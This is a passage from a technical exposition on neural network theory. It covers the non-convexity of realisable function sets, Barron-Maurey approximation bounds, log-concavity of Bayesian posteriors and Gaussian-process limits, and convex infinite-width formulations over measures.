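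Now let both targets be 1 and use the squared loss $\tfrac12 (f(-1)-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (f(1)-1)^2$. With two neurons, the functions with loss at most 0.6 fill a disc around $(1,1)$. With one neuron, they form two separate segments, one on each axis. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have loss 0.5, and their midpoint has loss 0.25, but one neuron cannot produce the midpoint.

Adding a threshold lets one neuron be active at both inputs, so it can reach every pair of outputs with the same sign. The set of reachable outputs is still not convex, because it contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ but not their midpoint. Montúfar (2024), in *Deep Learning*, describes the general case of $n$ inputs on a line. With positive outer weights, one neuron with a threshold reaches the non-negative multiples of the points on a certain chain of line segments. A sum of $m$ such neurons reaches the non-negative multiples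 of weighted averages of any $m$ points on the chain.

On $n$ training inputs, $n$ neurons are always enough to make the set of realisable outputs convex if the outer weights are free. Each neuron produces a vector of $n$ outputs, and the vectors from all possible neurons span a linear subspace. Some of these vectors form a basis of the subspace, which has at most $n$ members. Combining the corresponding neurons with suitable outer weights gives every vector in the subspace, so the set of realisable outputs is the whole subspace, which is convex.

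### Networks of fixed size

This argument concerns only the functions' values on the training inputs. No fixed width is enough on a whole region of inputs unless the activation function is a polynomial, by the theorem of Petersen and colleagues mentioned earlier (which assumes a mild smoothness condition).

Petersen and colleagues prove that the realisable set is not convex for non-polynomial activations by bounding its number of linearly independent centres. A centre of a set is a member that can be joined to every other member by a straight segment inside the set. The zero function is a centre of the realisable set, because scaling the last layer's weights scales the function. The realisable set has at most as many linearly independent centres as the network has weights. In a convex set every member is a centre, so a convex realisable set would contain only finitely many linearly independent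 functions. But shifting a network's input gives another network of the same size, and unless the activation is a polynomial, these shifts produce infinitely many linearly independent functions. For the polynomial activation $x^m$ and a single input, the realisable set of a two-layer network is convex exactly when the network has at least $m$ neurons.

Petersen and colleagues rule out even approximate convexity for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks of fixed size. Approximate convexity might have been enough, since a finite data set limits the achievable accuracy anyway. They call a set $\varepsilon$-convex if every point of its convex hull is within $\varepsilon$ of the set, and prove that the set of functions these networks can represent is not $\varepsilon$-convex for any $\varepsilon$, however large. The example with one neuron and two data points shows why. The average of $(2s, 0)$ and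 $(0, 2s)$ is $(s, s)$, which is a distance $s$ from the nearest axis, and $s$ can be as large as we like.

The argument needs functions of unlimited size. If we limit the total size of the outer weights, the gap is bounded, and it shrinks as the network gets wider.

### How width repairs the non-convexity

The average of two networks of width $m$ is a network of width $2m$, by the same side-by-side construction that made the induced regulariser convex. If both networks fit the data, so does their average. Averaging $k$ networks this way takes $km$ neurons, so representing every function in the convex hull exactly could take unlimited width.

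Getting close to it is much cheaper. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, uses a lemma credited to Maurey. Suppose every member of a set has norm at most $b$, and $h$ is a weighted average of members. Then for every $K$ there are members $g_1, \ldots, g_K$, possibly with repeats, such that

$$\Big\| h - \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K g_k \Big\|^2 \le \frac{b^2 - \|h\|^2}{K}.$$

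To prove it, we draw the $g_k$ independently at random, choosing each member with probability equal to its weight in $h$. Every draw has mean $h$, so the cross terms in the squared error average to zero. The expected squared error is therefore $1/K$ times the variance of one draw, which is at most $b^2 - \|h\|^2$. At least one choice of the $g_k$ must have a squared error no larger than this expected value.

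In the two-point example, let $h = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ be the average of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that $b = 1$ and $\|h\|^2 = \tfrac12$. One draw always has squared error $\tfrac12$. With two draws, half of the outcomes contain both points and have no error, while the other half repeat a point and have squared error $\tfrac12$. The mean squared error is $\tfrac14$, which matches the formula.

For a network $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \max(0, w_j \cdot x)$, rescale the neurons so that every $w_j$ has length 1, and let $V = \sum_j |\alpha_j|$. Then $f$ is a weighted average of the functions $\pm V \max(0, w_j \cdot x)$, with weights $|\alpha_j|/V$. If all inputs have length at most $R$, these functions never exceed $VR$ in absolute value. The lemma then gives a network with $K$ neurons whose mean squared difference from $f$ is at most $V^2R^2/K$, no matter how wide the original was. *Depth Separation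 in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) uses the lemma this way to replace wide two-layer networks with narrow ones that have the same representation cost.

The inputs can follow any distribution, including the uniform distribution over the training examples. Suppose $f$ classifies every training example with margin $\kappa$. Wherever the smaller network makes a mistake, it differs from $f$ by at least $\kappa$, so it misclassifies at most a fraction $V^2R^2/(\kappa^2 K)$ of the examples. If $\kappa$ is a tenth of $VR$, 10,000 neurons are enough to classify at least 99% of the examples correctly, however many there are.

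The lemma also covers limits of ever wider networks. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) defines the variation of $f$ as the smallest $V$ for which $f/V$ lies in the closed convex hull of the signed neurons. Conversely, *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a function has finite variation if networks with a bounded total outer weight can approximate it to any accuracy.

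Barron found a large class of functions with finite variation. Let $C_f$ be the integral of $|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|$, where $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$, so that rapid oscillation makes $C_f$ large. On a ball of radius $r$, some network with $K$ sigmoid neurons approximates $f$ with mean squared error at most $(2rC_f)^2/K$. Barron compares this with using $K$ fixed functions and adjusting only their coefficients, which is a convex problem. With $d$ inputs, no choice of fixed functions guarantees a squared error below the order of $K^{-2/d}$ for the whole class. At $d = 20$, halving that bound takes about 1,000 times as many fixed functions, while halving the network's bound takes only twice as many neurons. The network's advantage comes from adapting its inner weights to the target, which also makes training non-convex. However, $C_f$ can grow exponentially with $d$.

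*From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the $1/K$ rate is for the squared error. The error itself falls like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many neurons. For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, the squared error can fall faster, like $K^{-(1 + 3/d)}$. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) proves that this exponent is the best possible for networks with bounded coefficients. The exponent is 2 for three inputs but only 1.01 for 300.

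All these results prove that a good narrow network exists, but they don't show that training finds it. Barron left open whether any algorithm could find one in polynomial time. Three decades later, McDonald and Barron still knew of no optimisation algorithm that provably trains a two-layer network in a polynomial number of steps when it has fewer neurons than examples and outer weights of order $1/K$.

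## Log-concavity of the posterior over functions

McDonald and Barron respond to this obstacle by sampling networks from a Bayesian posterior instead of optimising. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over networks, chosen before seeing any data. It multiplies the prior density by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed targets are under each network, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior. A prediction is an average of the networks' outputs over the posterior.

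If the likelihood is 1 for every network that fits the data and 0 for every other network, the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space, with the relative probabilities inside it unchanged. The Bayes point machine of Herbrich and colleagues uses the mean of such a posterior for linear classifiers with a uniform prior.

A log-concave prior times a log-concave likelihood gives a log-concave posterior, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms and a sum of concave functions is concave. The usual likelihoods are log-concave as functions of the network's outputs. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood is a negative multiple of the squared loss, and for classification it is minus the cross-entropy. The hard likelihood is also log-concave if the version space is convex, because its logarithm is 0 on the version space and $-\infty$ elsewhere. With these likelihoods,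 the posterior over functions is log-concave whenever the prior over functions is.

A "density over functions" here means the joint density of a function's values at a finite list of inputs, which may include both training inputs and new ones. Integrating out variables preserves log-concavity, so if the posterior is log-concave, the predicted output at any new input has a density with a single peak.

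Log-concavity also makes sampling tractable. The standard tool, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), is a random walk whose long-run share of time in each region equals that region's posterior probability. MCMC is useful only if the walk gets close to this long-run behaviour quickly, and according to McDonald and Barron, log-concavity is the most common condition under which one can prove that it does. Separate peaks can make convergence extremely slow. For example, if the density is the average of two Gaussian densities with standard deviation 1, centred at $-6$ and $6$, its value halfway between the peaks is about $3 \cdot 10^{-8}$ of its height at the peaks, so a sampler that moves in small steps will almost never cross from one peak to the other.

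### Why the posterior over weights is not log-concave

The earlier argument about reordering neurons also applies to the posterior, because the usual priors treat all neurons alike. Averaging a network's weights over all reorderings of its neurons makes the neurons identical. If the posterior over weights were log-concave, this averaging could never lower the posterior density.

With an odd activation function such as tanh, flipping the signs of a neuron's inner and outer weights doesn't change the function. Averaging a network's weights with those of its fully flipped copy gives all zeros, so a log-concave posterior over the weights would have its highest density at the zero network, whatever the data. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that this symmetry makes the posterior mean of each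 such weight zero. Averaging the weights over the posterior therefore gives a useless network, although averaging the functions can give a good prediction.

The example with two weights shows how far the posterior density can drop between its peaks. The loss $\tfrac12(2-aw)^2 + \tfrac12(a^2+w^2)$ is, up to an additive constant, the negative log posterior for Gaussian noise of variance 1 and standard normal priors on $a$ and $w$. The density at the origin is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of its height at the two peaks. With twenty copies of the same data point, it is about $3 \cdot 10^{-17}$ of the peak height. Every path between the peaks crosses $aw = 0$, where the density is never higher than at the origin.

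### Integrating over the weights

The posterior over functions adds up the probability of all weights that compute the same function, so copies that differ only by a symmetry no longer form separate peaks. Whether the result is log-concave depends on the width, as we can see in a linear network with one input and $m$ hidden neurons, $f(x) = \theta x$ with

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{j=1}^m a_j w_j.$$

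Give all weights independent standard normal priors. To find the prior on $\theta$, let $u_j = (a_j + w_j)/\sqrt2$ and $v_j = (a_j - w_j)/\sqrt2$. These are again independent standard normal variables, and $a_j w_j = \tfrac12(u_j^2 - v_j^2)$. Hence

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2\sqrt m}\Big( \sum_j u_j^2 - \sum_j v_j^2 \Big).$$

Each of the two sums has a chi-squared distribution, with density proportional to $s^{m/2-1}e^{-s/2}$ for $s > 0$. The logarithm of this density is $(m/2-1)\log s - s/2$ plus a constant, which is concave exactly when $m \ge 2$. The difference of two independent variables with log-concave densities also has a log-concave density, because their joint density is log-concave and integrating out one variable preserves this. So the prior on $\theta$ is log-concave for every $m \ge 2$:

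- **One neuron.** The density is $K_0(|\theta|)/\pi$, where $K_0$ is a Bessel function. It is infinite at $\theta = 0$ and finite everywhere else, which is impossible for a log-concave density.
- **Two neurons.** The chi-squared densities are exponential, and $\theta$ has the Laplace density $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}e^{-\sqrt2|\theta|}$.
- **Many neurons.** By the central limit theorem, the distribution of $\theta$ approaches a standard Gaussian.

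With one neuron, the posterior can have several peaks even in function space. If the target is 2 at $x = 1$ and the noise has standard deviation $\tfrac12$, the posterior density of $\theta$ has an infinite peak at 0 and another peak near 1.7.

Training with weight decay does something different with the same prior. It minimises over the weights that produce $\theta$ instead of integrating over them. The negative log prior of the weights is $\tfrac12\sum_j(a_j^2 + w_j^2)$ plus a constant, and

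$$\tfrac12\sum_j(a_j^2 + w_j^2) \;\ge\; \sum_j |a_j w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt m\,|\theta|.$$

Both inequalities hold with equality when all the products are equal and $|a_j| = |w_j|$, so the induced regulariser is $\sqrt m|\theta|$. It is convex for every $m$, including $m = 1$, where the prior on $\theta$ is not log-concave. A convex induced regulariser therefore does not guarantee a log-concave posterior over functions.

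Minimising and integrating give the same penalty up to a constant at $m = 2$, but very different penalties in wide networks. With 100 neurons, moving from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 1$ raises the minimised penalty by 10 but the negative log of the integrated prior by only about 0.5. The lowest-penalty weights that produce $\theta = 1$ are much less probable than zero weights, but a great many other settings also produce $\theta = 1$, and only integration includes them.

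### The Gaussian-process limit

For nonlinear networks, it helps to fix the inner weights first. The output is then linear in the outer weights. If these have independent Gaussian priors with variance $1/m$, the function's values at any list of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance

$$\hat K(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x'),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. The prior over functions is a mixture of these Gaussians, one for each setting of the inner weights, and mixing can destroy log-concavity. But as $m$ grows, the average in $\hat K$ settles at a fixed value $K(x,x')$ by the law of large numbers. The mixture then reduces to a single Gaussian, which is log-concave.

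Radford Neal proved this limit for one hidden layer in 1996 using the central limit theorem, which applies because the output is a sum of independent contributions from the neurons. The limiting distribution over functions is a Gaussian process, meaning that a function's values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland et al., 2018) extended the result to any fixed number of hidden layers. Depth makes the proof harder because the signals entering the later layers are only approximately Gaussian at finite width. The theorem allows the layer widths to grow at different rates and requires the activation function to satisfy $|\phi(u)| \le c + b|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $b$, as all the common ones do.

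These results concern the prior, but *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that the exact posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process. This holds if the likelihood is continuous and bounded, depends on the weights only through the outputs, and has a positive average under the limiting prior. The posterior average of a quantity $h$ is the prior average of the product of $h$ and the likelihood, divided by the prior average of the likelihood. Both prior averages converge when $h$ is continuous and bounded, so the posterior average does too. The limiting posterior is Gaussian if the noise is Gaussian. For classification with the cross-entropy loss, it is not Gaussian but is still log-concave.

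The hard likelihood is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover it. For classification with a margin, the same conclusion follows if the version space has positive probability under the limiting prior and its boundary has probability zero. Exact interpolation usually has prior probability zero, so one has to allow some noise and then shrink it.

To test the theorem without MCMC, Hron and colleagues drew 2 million networks from the prior at each of four widths and accepted each with probability equal to its likelihood, scaled to be at most 1. This gives exact posterior samples but is practical only for tiny data sets, and even on those, fewer than 0.5% of the draws were accepted. As the width rose from 1 to 1,000 in a network with three hidden layers, the posterior mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process. Matthews and colleagues used MCMC on six small data sets and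 found close agreement between finite networks and Gaussian processes on five of them.

Convergence does not make the posterior log-concave at any finite width. In the earlier example with inputs $-1$ and $1$ and no thresholds, one ReLU neuron could only produce pairs $(f(-1), f(1))$ on the two axes. In the infinite-width limit, the two values are independent Gaussians with variance $\tfrac12$, so the prior is log-concave. But at any finite width $m$, all inner weights have the same sign with probability $2^{1-m}$, and one of the two outputs is then exactly zero. For $m \ge 2$ the prior is spread over the whole plane but also puts positive probability on the two axes, which no log-concave distribution can do. At $m = 20$ this affects only about 2 draws in a million, so it hardly matters for predictions.

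### Carrying the limit back to the weights

Hron and colleagues show that the posterior of any fixed group of weights, apart from the output threshold, tends to its prior as the width grows. The network still learns from the data, but the information is spread thinly over more and more weights. We can infer little from this result about the joint posterior of all the weights in a finite network.

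A data-dependent change of variables gives a more useful limit, as Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, discovered. It starts from linear regression with inputs $X$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a standard normal prior on the coefficients $\theta$. The posterior is Gaussian, with covariance and mean

$$\Sigma = (I + \sigma^{-2}X^\top X)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^{-2}\Sigma X^\top y.$$

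The variable $\Sigma^{-1/2}(\theta - \mu)$ therefore has a standard normal posterior. When a network's hidden weights are held fixed, its last layer is a linear regression on the outputs of the last hidden layer. Hron and colleagues apply the same transformation to the last layer's weights, using the $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the current hidden weights, and leave the hidden weights unchanged. The resulting map on all the weights is invertible.

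After this change, the last layer's variables are exactly standard normal at any width. The posterior of the hidden weights is their prior times a factor that depends on them only through the covariance $\hat K$ at the training inputs. In a wide network $\hat K$ is nearly constant, so this factor is too, and the posterior of the hidden weights is close to their prior. Hron and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from a standard Gaussian to the transformed posterior tends to zero as all layers widen. Without the transformation, it tends to the divergence between the Gaussian process's prior and posterior, which is positive.

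Closeness in this sense is weaker than log-concavity, since the density can still fail to be log-concave in regions of tiny probability. Its gradient is provably close to a Gaussian's except on a set of vanishing probability. Hron and colleagues caution that a sampler could in principle get stuck in such a set, though they did not see this happen. Their sampler produced up to 50 times as many effectively independent samples per step as the same method without the transformation. On the image data set CIFAR-10, the improvement was tenfold for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. ResNet-20, a convolutional network, improved that much only when the width of its last hidden layer roughly equaled or exceeded the number of training examples.

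*Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) uses a sampler designed for nearly Gaussian targets. Each proposal slightly shrinks the current transformed weights and adds Gaussian noise, in proportions that leave a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged. At any fixed step size, the probability of accepting a proposal tends to 1 as the network's width grows. In experiments with one hidden layer and 256 CIFAR-10 images, the method did poorly at small widths.

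Stable acceptance rates do not require the Gaussian-process limit. *Trace-class Gaussian priors for Bayesian learning of neural networks with MCMC* (Sell and Singh, 2020) uses decreasing prior variances so that an infinitely wide network still computes a well-defined function. The sampler's acceptance rate doesn't fall to zero as neurons are added, but a sampler that accepts most of its proposals can still fail to reach a distant peak of the posterior.

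### Log-concave coupling

The Gaussian-process limit needs far more neurons than training examples. McDonald and Barron look for log-concavity in narrower networks,

$$f_w(x) = \sum_{k=1}^K c_k\,\psi(w_k\cdot x), \qquad c_k = \pm\frac VK,$$

where the outer weights $c_k$ are fixed. The inputs have $d$ coordinates between $-1$ and $1$. Each inner vector $w_k$ has a uniform prior on the set where the absolute values of its coordinates sum to at most 1. The activation function satisfies $\psi(0) = 0$, and on $[-1,1]$ the constants $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, all at least 1, bound the absolute values of $\psi$, $\psi'$ and $\psi''$. This allows a scaled tanh or the squared ReLU but not the ReLU itself. With $N$ examples, errors $r_i = y_i - f_w(x_i)$ and a parameter $\beta$ that sets the influence of the data, the posterior on the allowed set is

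$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac\beta2\sum_{i=1}^N r_i^2\Big).$$

**The indefinite Hessian.** The second derivative of $\log p(w)$ in a direction $u = (u_1,\ldots,u_K)$ is

$$-\beta\sum_i\Big(\sum_k c_k\psi'(w_k\cdot x_i)\,u_k\cdot x_i\Big)^2 + \beta\sum_{i,k} r_i\,c_k\,\psi''(w_k\cdot x_i)\,(u_k\cdot x_i)^2.$$

The first sum can only lower it. The second sum can have either sign, because the errors, the outer weights and the curvature of $\psi$ can each have either sign. This second sum would be zero if $\psi$ were linear.

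For every example $i$ and neuron $k$, we draw an auxiliary Gaussian variable $\xi_{i,k}$ with mean $w_k\cdot x_i$ and variance $1/\rho$, which is a noisy copy of the neuron's input. Adding these variables leaves the distribution of $w$ unchanged, so we can sample from the posterior by drawing $\xi$ from $p(\xi)$ and then $w$ from $p(w|\xi)$.

**The density of the weights given $\xi$.** Conditioning on $\xi$ adds $-\tfrac\rho2\sum_{i,k}(\xi_{i,k} - w_k\cdot x_i)^2$ to the log-density. In the second derivative, the indefinite sum becomes

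$$\sum_{i,k}\big(\beta\,r_i\,c_k\,\psi''(w_k\cdot x_i) - \rho\big)(u_k\cdot x_i)^2.$$

The errors are at most $C = \max_i|y_i| + a_0V$ in absolute value, so if $\rho \ge a_2\beta CV/K$, every term is at most zero and $p(w|\xi)$ is log-concave. McDonald and Barron use twice this minimum because they also restrict $\xi$ to a convex set that contains it with probability at least $1-\delta$, and this restriction slightly changes the Hessian.

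**The density of $\xi$.** Writing $z$ for the list of all the neurons' inputs $w_k\cdot x_i$, we have

$$\nabla^2\log p(\xi) = \rho\,\big(-I + \rho\operatorname{Cov}[z\,|\,\xi]\big).$$

So $p(\xi)$ is log-concave if, given $\xi$, no combination of the entries of $z$ with coefficients of length 1 has variance above $1/\rho$. High input dimension helps here, because under the prior each coordinate of $w_k$ is of order $1/d$, and positive and negative terms in $w_k\cdot x_i$ largely cancel. McDonald and Barron prove that both densities are log-concave if $\delta \le 0.05$, $\beta N \ge 2$, $K \ge 2$ and

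$$K\big[\log(2Kd) + \log(1/\delta)\big] \le \beta N, \qquad Kd \ge A_3(\beta N)^2,$$

$$A_3 = 8\sqrt e\,a_2(CV)^{3/2}\Big[2a_1 + 8a_2 + 2\sqrt{a_2\,CV}\Big].$$

Sampling from $p(\xi)$ requires the gradient of its logarithm, which is $\rho(-\xi + \mathbb E[z|\xi])$. This gradient has no closed form, but an inner sampler for $p(w|\xi)$ can estimate the expectation, so the procedure samples only from log-concave densities. McDonald and Barron leave the choice of sampler and its settings to future work.

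The constants are large. Let $a_0 = a_1 = a_2 = V = 1$, $|y_i| \le 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $C = 2$ and $A_3$ is about 480. With $K = 2$ neurons and $\beta N = 40$, the inputs need about 380,000 coordinates. Three neurons would violate the upper limit on $K$. A later theorem in the same paper has different constants, which raise $A_3$ to about 780 and the number of coordinates to about 620,000. McDonald and Barron suggest reaching the required dimension by repeating the input coordinates many times, which leaves the set of functions unchanged but alters the prior on them.

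In so many dimensions, the prior largely prevents learning. At $d = 380{,}000$, a neuron's input $w_k\cdot x_i$ has a prior standard deviation of at most about 0.002, although values up to 1 are possible. The probability that it exceeds 0.02 in absolute value is below $e^{-37}$. The likelihood is too weak to offset this, since a perfect fit has at most $e^{\beta N/2} = e^{20}$ times the likelihood of the zero network, and nearly all networks drawn from this prior are close to the zero network. Almost all the posterior probability is therefore on networks whose output at any given input is within 0.02 of zero, even if the targets are as large as 1.

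McDonald and Barron acknowledge that they could not combine fast sampling with their statistical guarantee. The guarantee uses a discrete version of the prior, with weights on a grid of spacing $1/M$, and gives a bound of order $(\log d/N)^{1/4}$ on the squared prediction error. The guarantee requires $MK$ to be of smaller order than $N$, whereas fast sampling needs $M$ to be of larger order than $N$. They conjecture that the covariance of the weights given $\xi$ is never larger than a constant multiple of their prior covariance. If so, $Kd$ would only need to be of order $\beta N$. If the constant is 1, a few hundred parameters would be enough in the example, instead of about 770,000.

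For Gaussian priors, a theorem of Caffarelli implies the conjectured bound. In *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024), McDonald and Barron use it to add one neuron at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. The density of $\xi$ is then log-concave in every dimension if the prior variance is small enough. However, their explicit threshold is so low that the posterior over the new neuron's weights is already log-concave without $\xi$, since the prior's curvature outweighs any positive curvature from the data. The coupling is useful only at larger variances, and they prove that some of these also work, but not how large they can be.

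### Posteriors with several peaks

Outside these regimes, the posterior over functions can have several peaks. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) replace the continuous prior on the inner weights with a finite list of candidates. For each candidate, inferring the last layer is a linear regression. The predictive distribution at a new input is therefore exactly a mixture of Gaussians, one per candidate, each weighted in proportion to how well its candidate explains the training data.

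With 200,000 candidates drawn from a Gaussian and inputs of dimension 100, the predictions had several peaks for some combinations of width and sample size. When the width was close to the number of examples, a single candidate often dominated. Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 candidates that explain the training data equally well and are not reorderings or rescalings of each other, and the predictions from these also had several peaks. The spread of the predictions did not shrink as the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grew in proportion.

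The evidence concerns a discrete prior, and Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a continuous one might fill in the gaps between the peaks. A finite list of Gaussians is more likely to have gaps than a continuous mixture. But the mechanism carries over to continuous priors. Candidates with different hidden features can fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. This disagreement disappears in the Gaussian-process limit only because all the candidates end up with the same covariance.

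Some priors keep the covariance random even at infinite width. If the outer weights have unbounded variance, the central limit theorem no longer applies, and the limit is a stable process. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that this limit is a mixture of Gaussians with a random covariance. Its tails follow a power law, which is too heavy for a log-concave density, whose tails must decay at least exponentially.

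The Cauchy density $1/(\pi(1+\theta^2))$ is the simplest case. Suppose a function value $\theta$ has this prior, and we observe 10 with Gaussian noise of variance 10. Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives

$$(\theta - 2)(\theta^2 - 8\theta + 5) = 0.$$

The posterior has peaks at $4 \pm \sqrt{11}$, or about 0.68 and 7.32, and a dip at 2. One peak corresponds to the observation being mostly noise, and the other to it being mostly signal. Infinite width therefore does not guarantee a log-concave posterior, even with a log-concave likelihood.

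There are good reasons to want such a prior. Neal pointed out that heavy tails let a few neurons dominate the output, while in the Gaussian limit the contributions of individual neurons average out. In the experiments of Loría and Bhadra, the heavy-tailed limit predicted functions with jumps better than Gaussian processes or finite Bayesian networks did. It can also learn its covariance from the data, which a Gaussian process with a fixed covariance cannot. In the Gaussian-process limit, log-concavity comes at the price of fixed features. (The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in certain very wide networks, is likewise fixed.)

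Sampling from finite networks can work well without log-concavity. Kobialka and colleagues study the linear network from the earlier example, without the factor $1/\sqrt m$. They find that the posterior of a pair of weights is shaped like a butterfly when there is one neuron, and looks increasingly like the prior as neurons are added. For a given nonzero slope of the function, the most probable weights are two opposite points if there is one neuron, but form a sphere if there are several. With several neurons, a sampler can therefore move from one optimum to the opposite one without crossing a region of low density. But the sphere is centred on the zero network, which has lower density than the sphere when the data clearly favour a nonzero slope, so in that case the posterior over the weights is still not log-concave.

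Kobialka and colleagues see similar patterns in deeper ReLU networks, using up to 10 million samples from 10,000 separate chains. In small networks the sampler stayed near distinct peaks, while in larger ones most weights had smooth distributions similar to the prior. These distributions cover only one or two weights at a time, though, and the full set of weights remained correlated in intricate ways. Predictive accuracy stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, which they take as evidence that sampling is practical for such networks. This suggests that a modest number of chains can represent the predictions well, but the posterior over functions could still have either one peak or several that a few chains happen to cover.

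## Infinitely wide networks as convex problems over measures

In the Gaussian-process limit, an infinitely wide network has fixed features. Another way of making a network infinitely wide lets the features depend on the data and makes training convex. *Convex Neural Networks*, by Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, describes a network that contains every possible hidden neuron, so training only has to set the outer weights.

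For ReLU neurons, a signed measure $\mu$ describes such a network. It assigns a positive or negative amount of weight to every region of the sphere of unit vectors $w$, and the output is

$$f(x) = \int_{\|w\|=1} \max(0, w\cdot x)\, d\mu(w).$$

A finite network is the special case in which $\mu$ has a point mass $\alpha_j$ at each $w_j$ and nothing elsewhere. The total variation $\|\mu\|$ is the total amount of weight, with negative weight counted as positive. For a finite network it is $\sum_j |\alpha_j|$, the $\ell_1$ norm of the outer weights. Training becomes

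$$\min_\mu \; \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\Big(\int \max(0,w\cdot x_i)\,d\mu(w),\; y_i\Big) + \lambda\|\mu\|.$$

This problem is convex because the outputs are linear in $\mu$, the loss is convex in the outputs, and norms are convex. Bengio and colleagues call the lemma trivial but the basis for everything else.

Working with measures removes some of the earlier obstacles. Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have the same measure. Gradient descent on a single ReLU neuron with target 2 was stuck at $w = -1$, but over measures, adding a small mass $\varepsilon$ at $w = 1$ lowers the loss from 2 to $\tfrac12(2-\varepsilon)^2$.

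### Weight decay as an ℓ1 penalty

Ordinary weight decay penalises the squares of both layers' weights, not the total variation of a measure. But a ReLU neuron computes the same function with the rescaled weights $cw$ and $\alpha/c$, for any $c > 0$, and their penalty satisfies

$$c^2\|w\|^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{c^2} \;\ge\; 2|\alpha|\,\|w\|.$$

Equality holds at $c^2 = |\alpha|/\|w\|$, where the two layers' weights have equal norm. For example, $w = (3,4)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ have a penalty of $25.04$. Rescaling them with $c = 0.2$ gives $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 1$, which compute the same function with a penalty of $2$.

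The measure represents this neuron as a point mass $\alpha\|w\|$ at the unit vector $w/\|w\|$. Once every neuron is balanced, the penalty $\beta\sum_j(\|w_j\|^2+\alpha_j^2)$ equals $2\beta\|\mu\|$, so weight decay of strength $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda = 2\beta$. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) extends this argument to networks with unpenalized thresholds, where the rescaling also multiplies the threshold by $c$.

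### How many neurons an optimal solution needs

Although the convex problem allows infinitely many neurons, some optimal solution always uses only finitely many. Savarese and colleagues credit the general theorem, which guarantees an optimal solution with at most $n+1$ neurons for $n$ examples, to Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*. Bengio and colleagues had proved the same limit for the hinge loss used in classification, $\max(0, 1 - yf)$. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, gives a limit of $n$, which matches Haeffele and Vidal's bound.

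The proof uses only the outputs on the training inputs, which form a vector with $n$ entries. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in $n$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $n+1$ points of the set. So for any measure, there is a network of at most $n+1$ neurons with the same training outputs and no larger penalty.

We can then remove one more neuron. Let $h_j$ be the training outputs of neuron $j$, multiplied by the sign of its outer weight, so that the network's outputs are $\sum_j a_j h_j$ with every $a_j > 0$. If there are more than $n$ neurons, the vectors $h_j$ are linearly dependent, so $\sum_j c_j h_j = 0$ for some coefficients $c_j$ that are not all zero. We can assume $\sum_j c_j \ge 0$, flipping the sign of every $c_j$ if necessary. For $t \ge 0$, replacing each $a_j$ by $a_j - tc_j$ leaves the outputs unchanged and does not raise the penalty.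 As $t$ grows from zero, some $a_j - tc_j$ eventually reaches zero, and we can remove that neuron.

The convex problem over measures is therefore exact for any network with at least $n$ neurons, but the theorem doesn't identify the neurons in the solution. Bach contrasts this with kernel methods, where the solution is also a combination of $n$ functions, but these are known in advance because each corresponds to a training input.

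### The functions with the smallest penalty

The variation norm of a function $f$ is the smallest total variation of any measure that represents it. It is the induced regulariser for functions on the whole input space, and is closely related to the variation that McDonald and Barron used.

For functions of a single input, Savarese and colleagues found an exact formula. If the thresholds are free of penalty, the smallest cost of representing $f$ is

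$$\max\Big( \int |f''(x)|\,dx,\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(\infty)| \Big).$$

Each kink contributes the size of its change in slope to the integral. A neuron with outer weight $\alpha$ changes the slope by $\alpha$ at its threshold and nowhere else, so the total outer weight must be at least the total change in slope. The second term covers the linear part of $f$. The function $x$ has no kinks, but writing it as $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ takes a total outer weight of 2. A tent with slopes $0, 1, -1, 0$ takes $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$.

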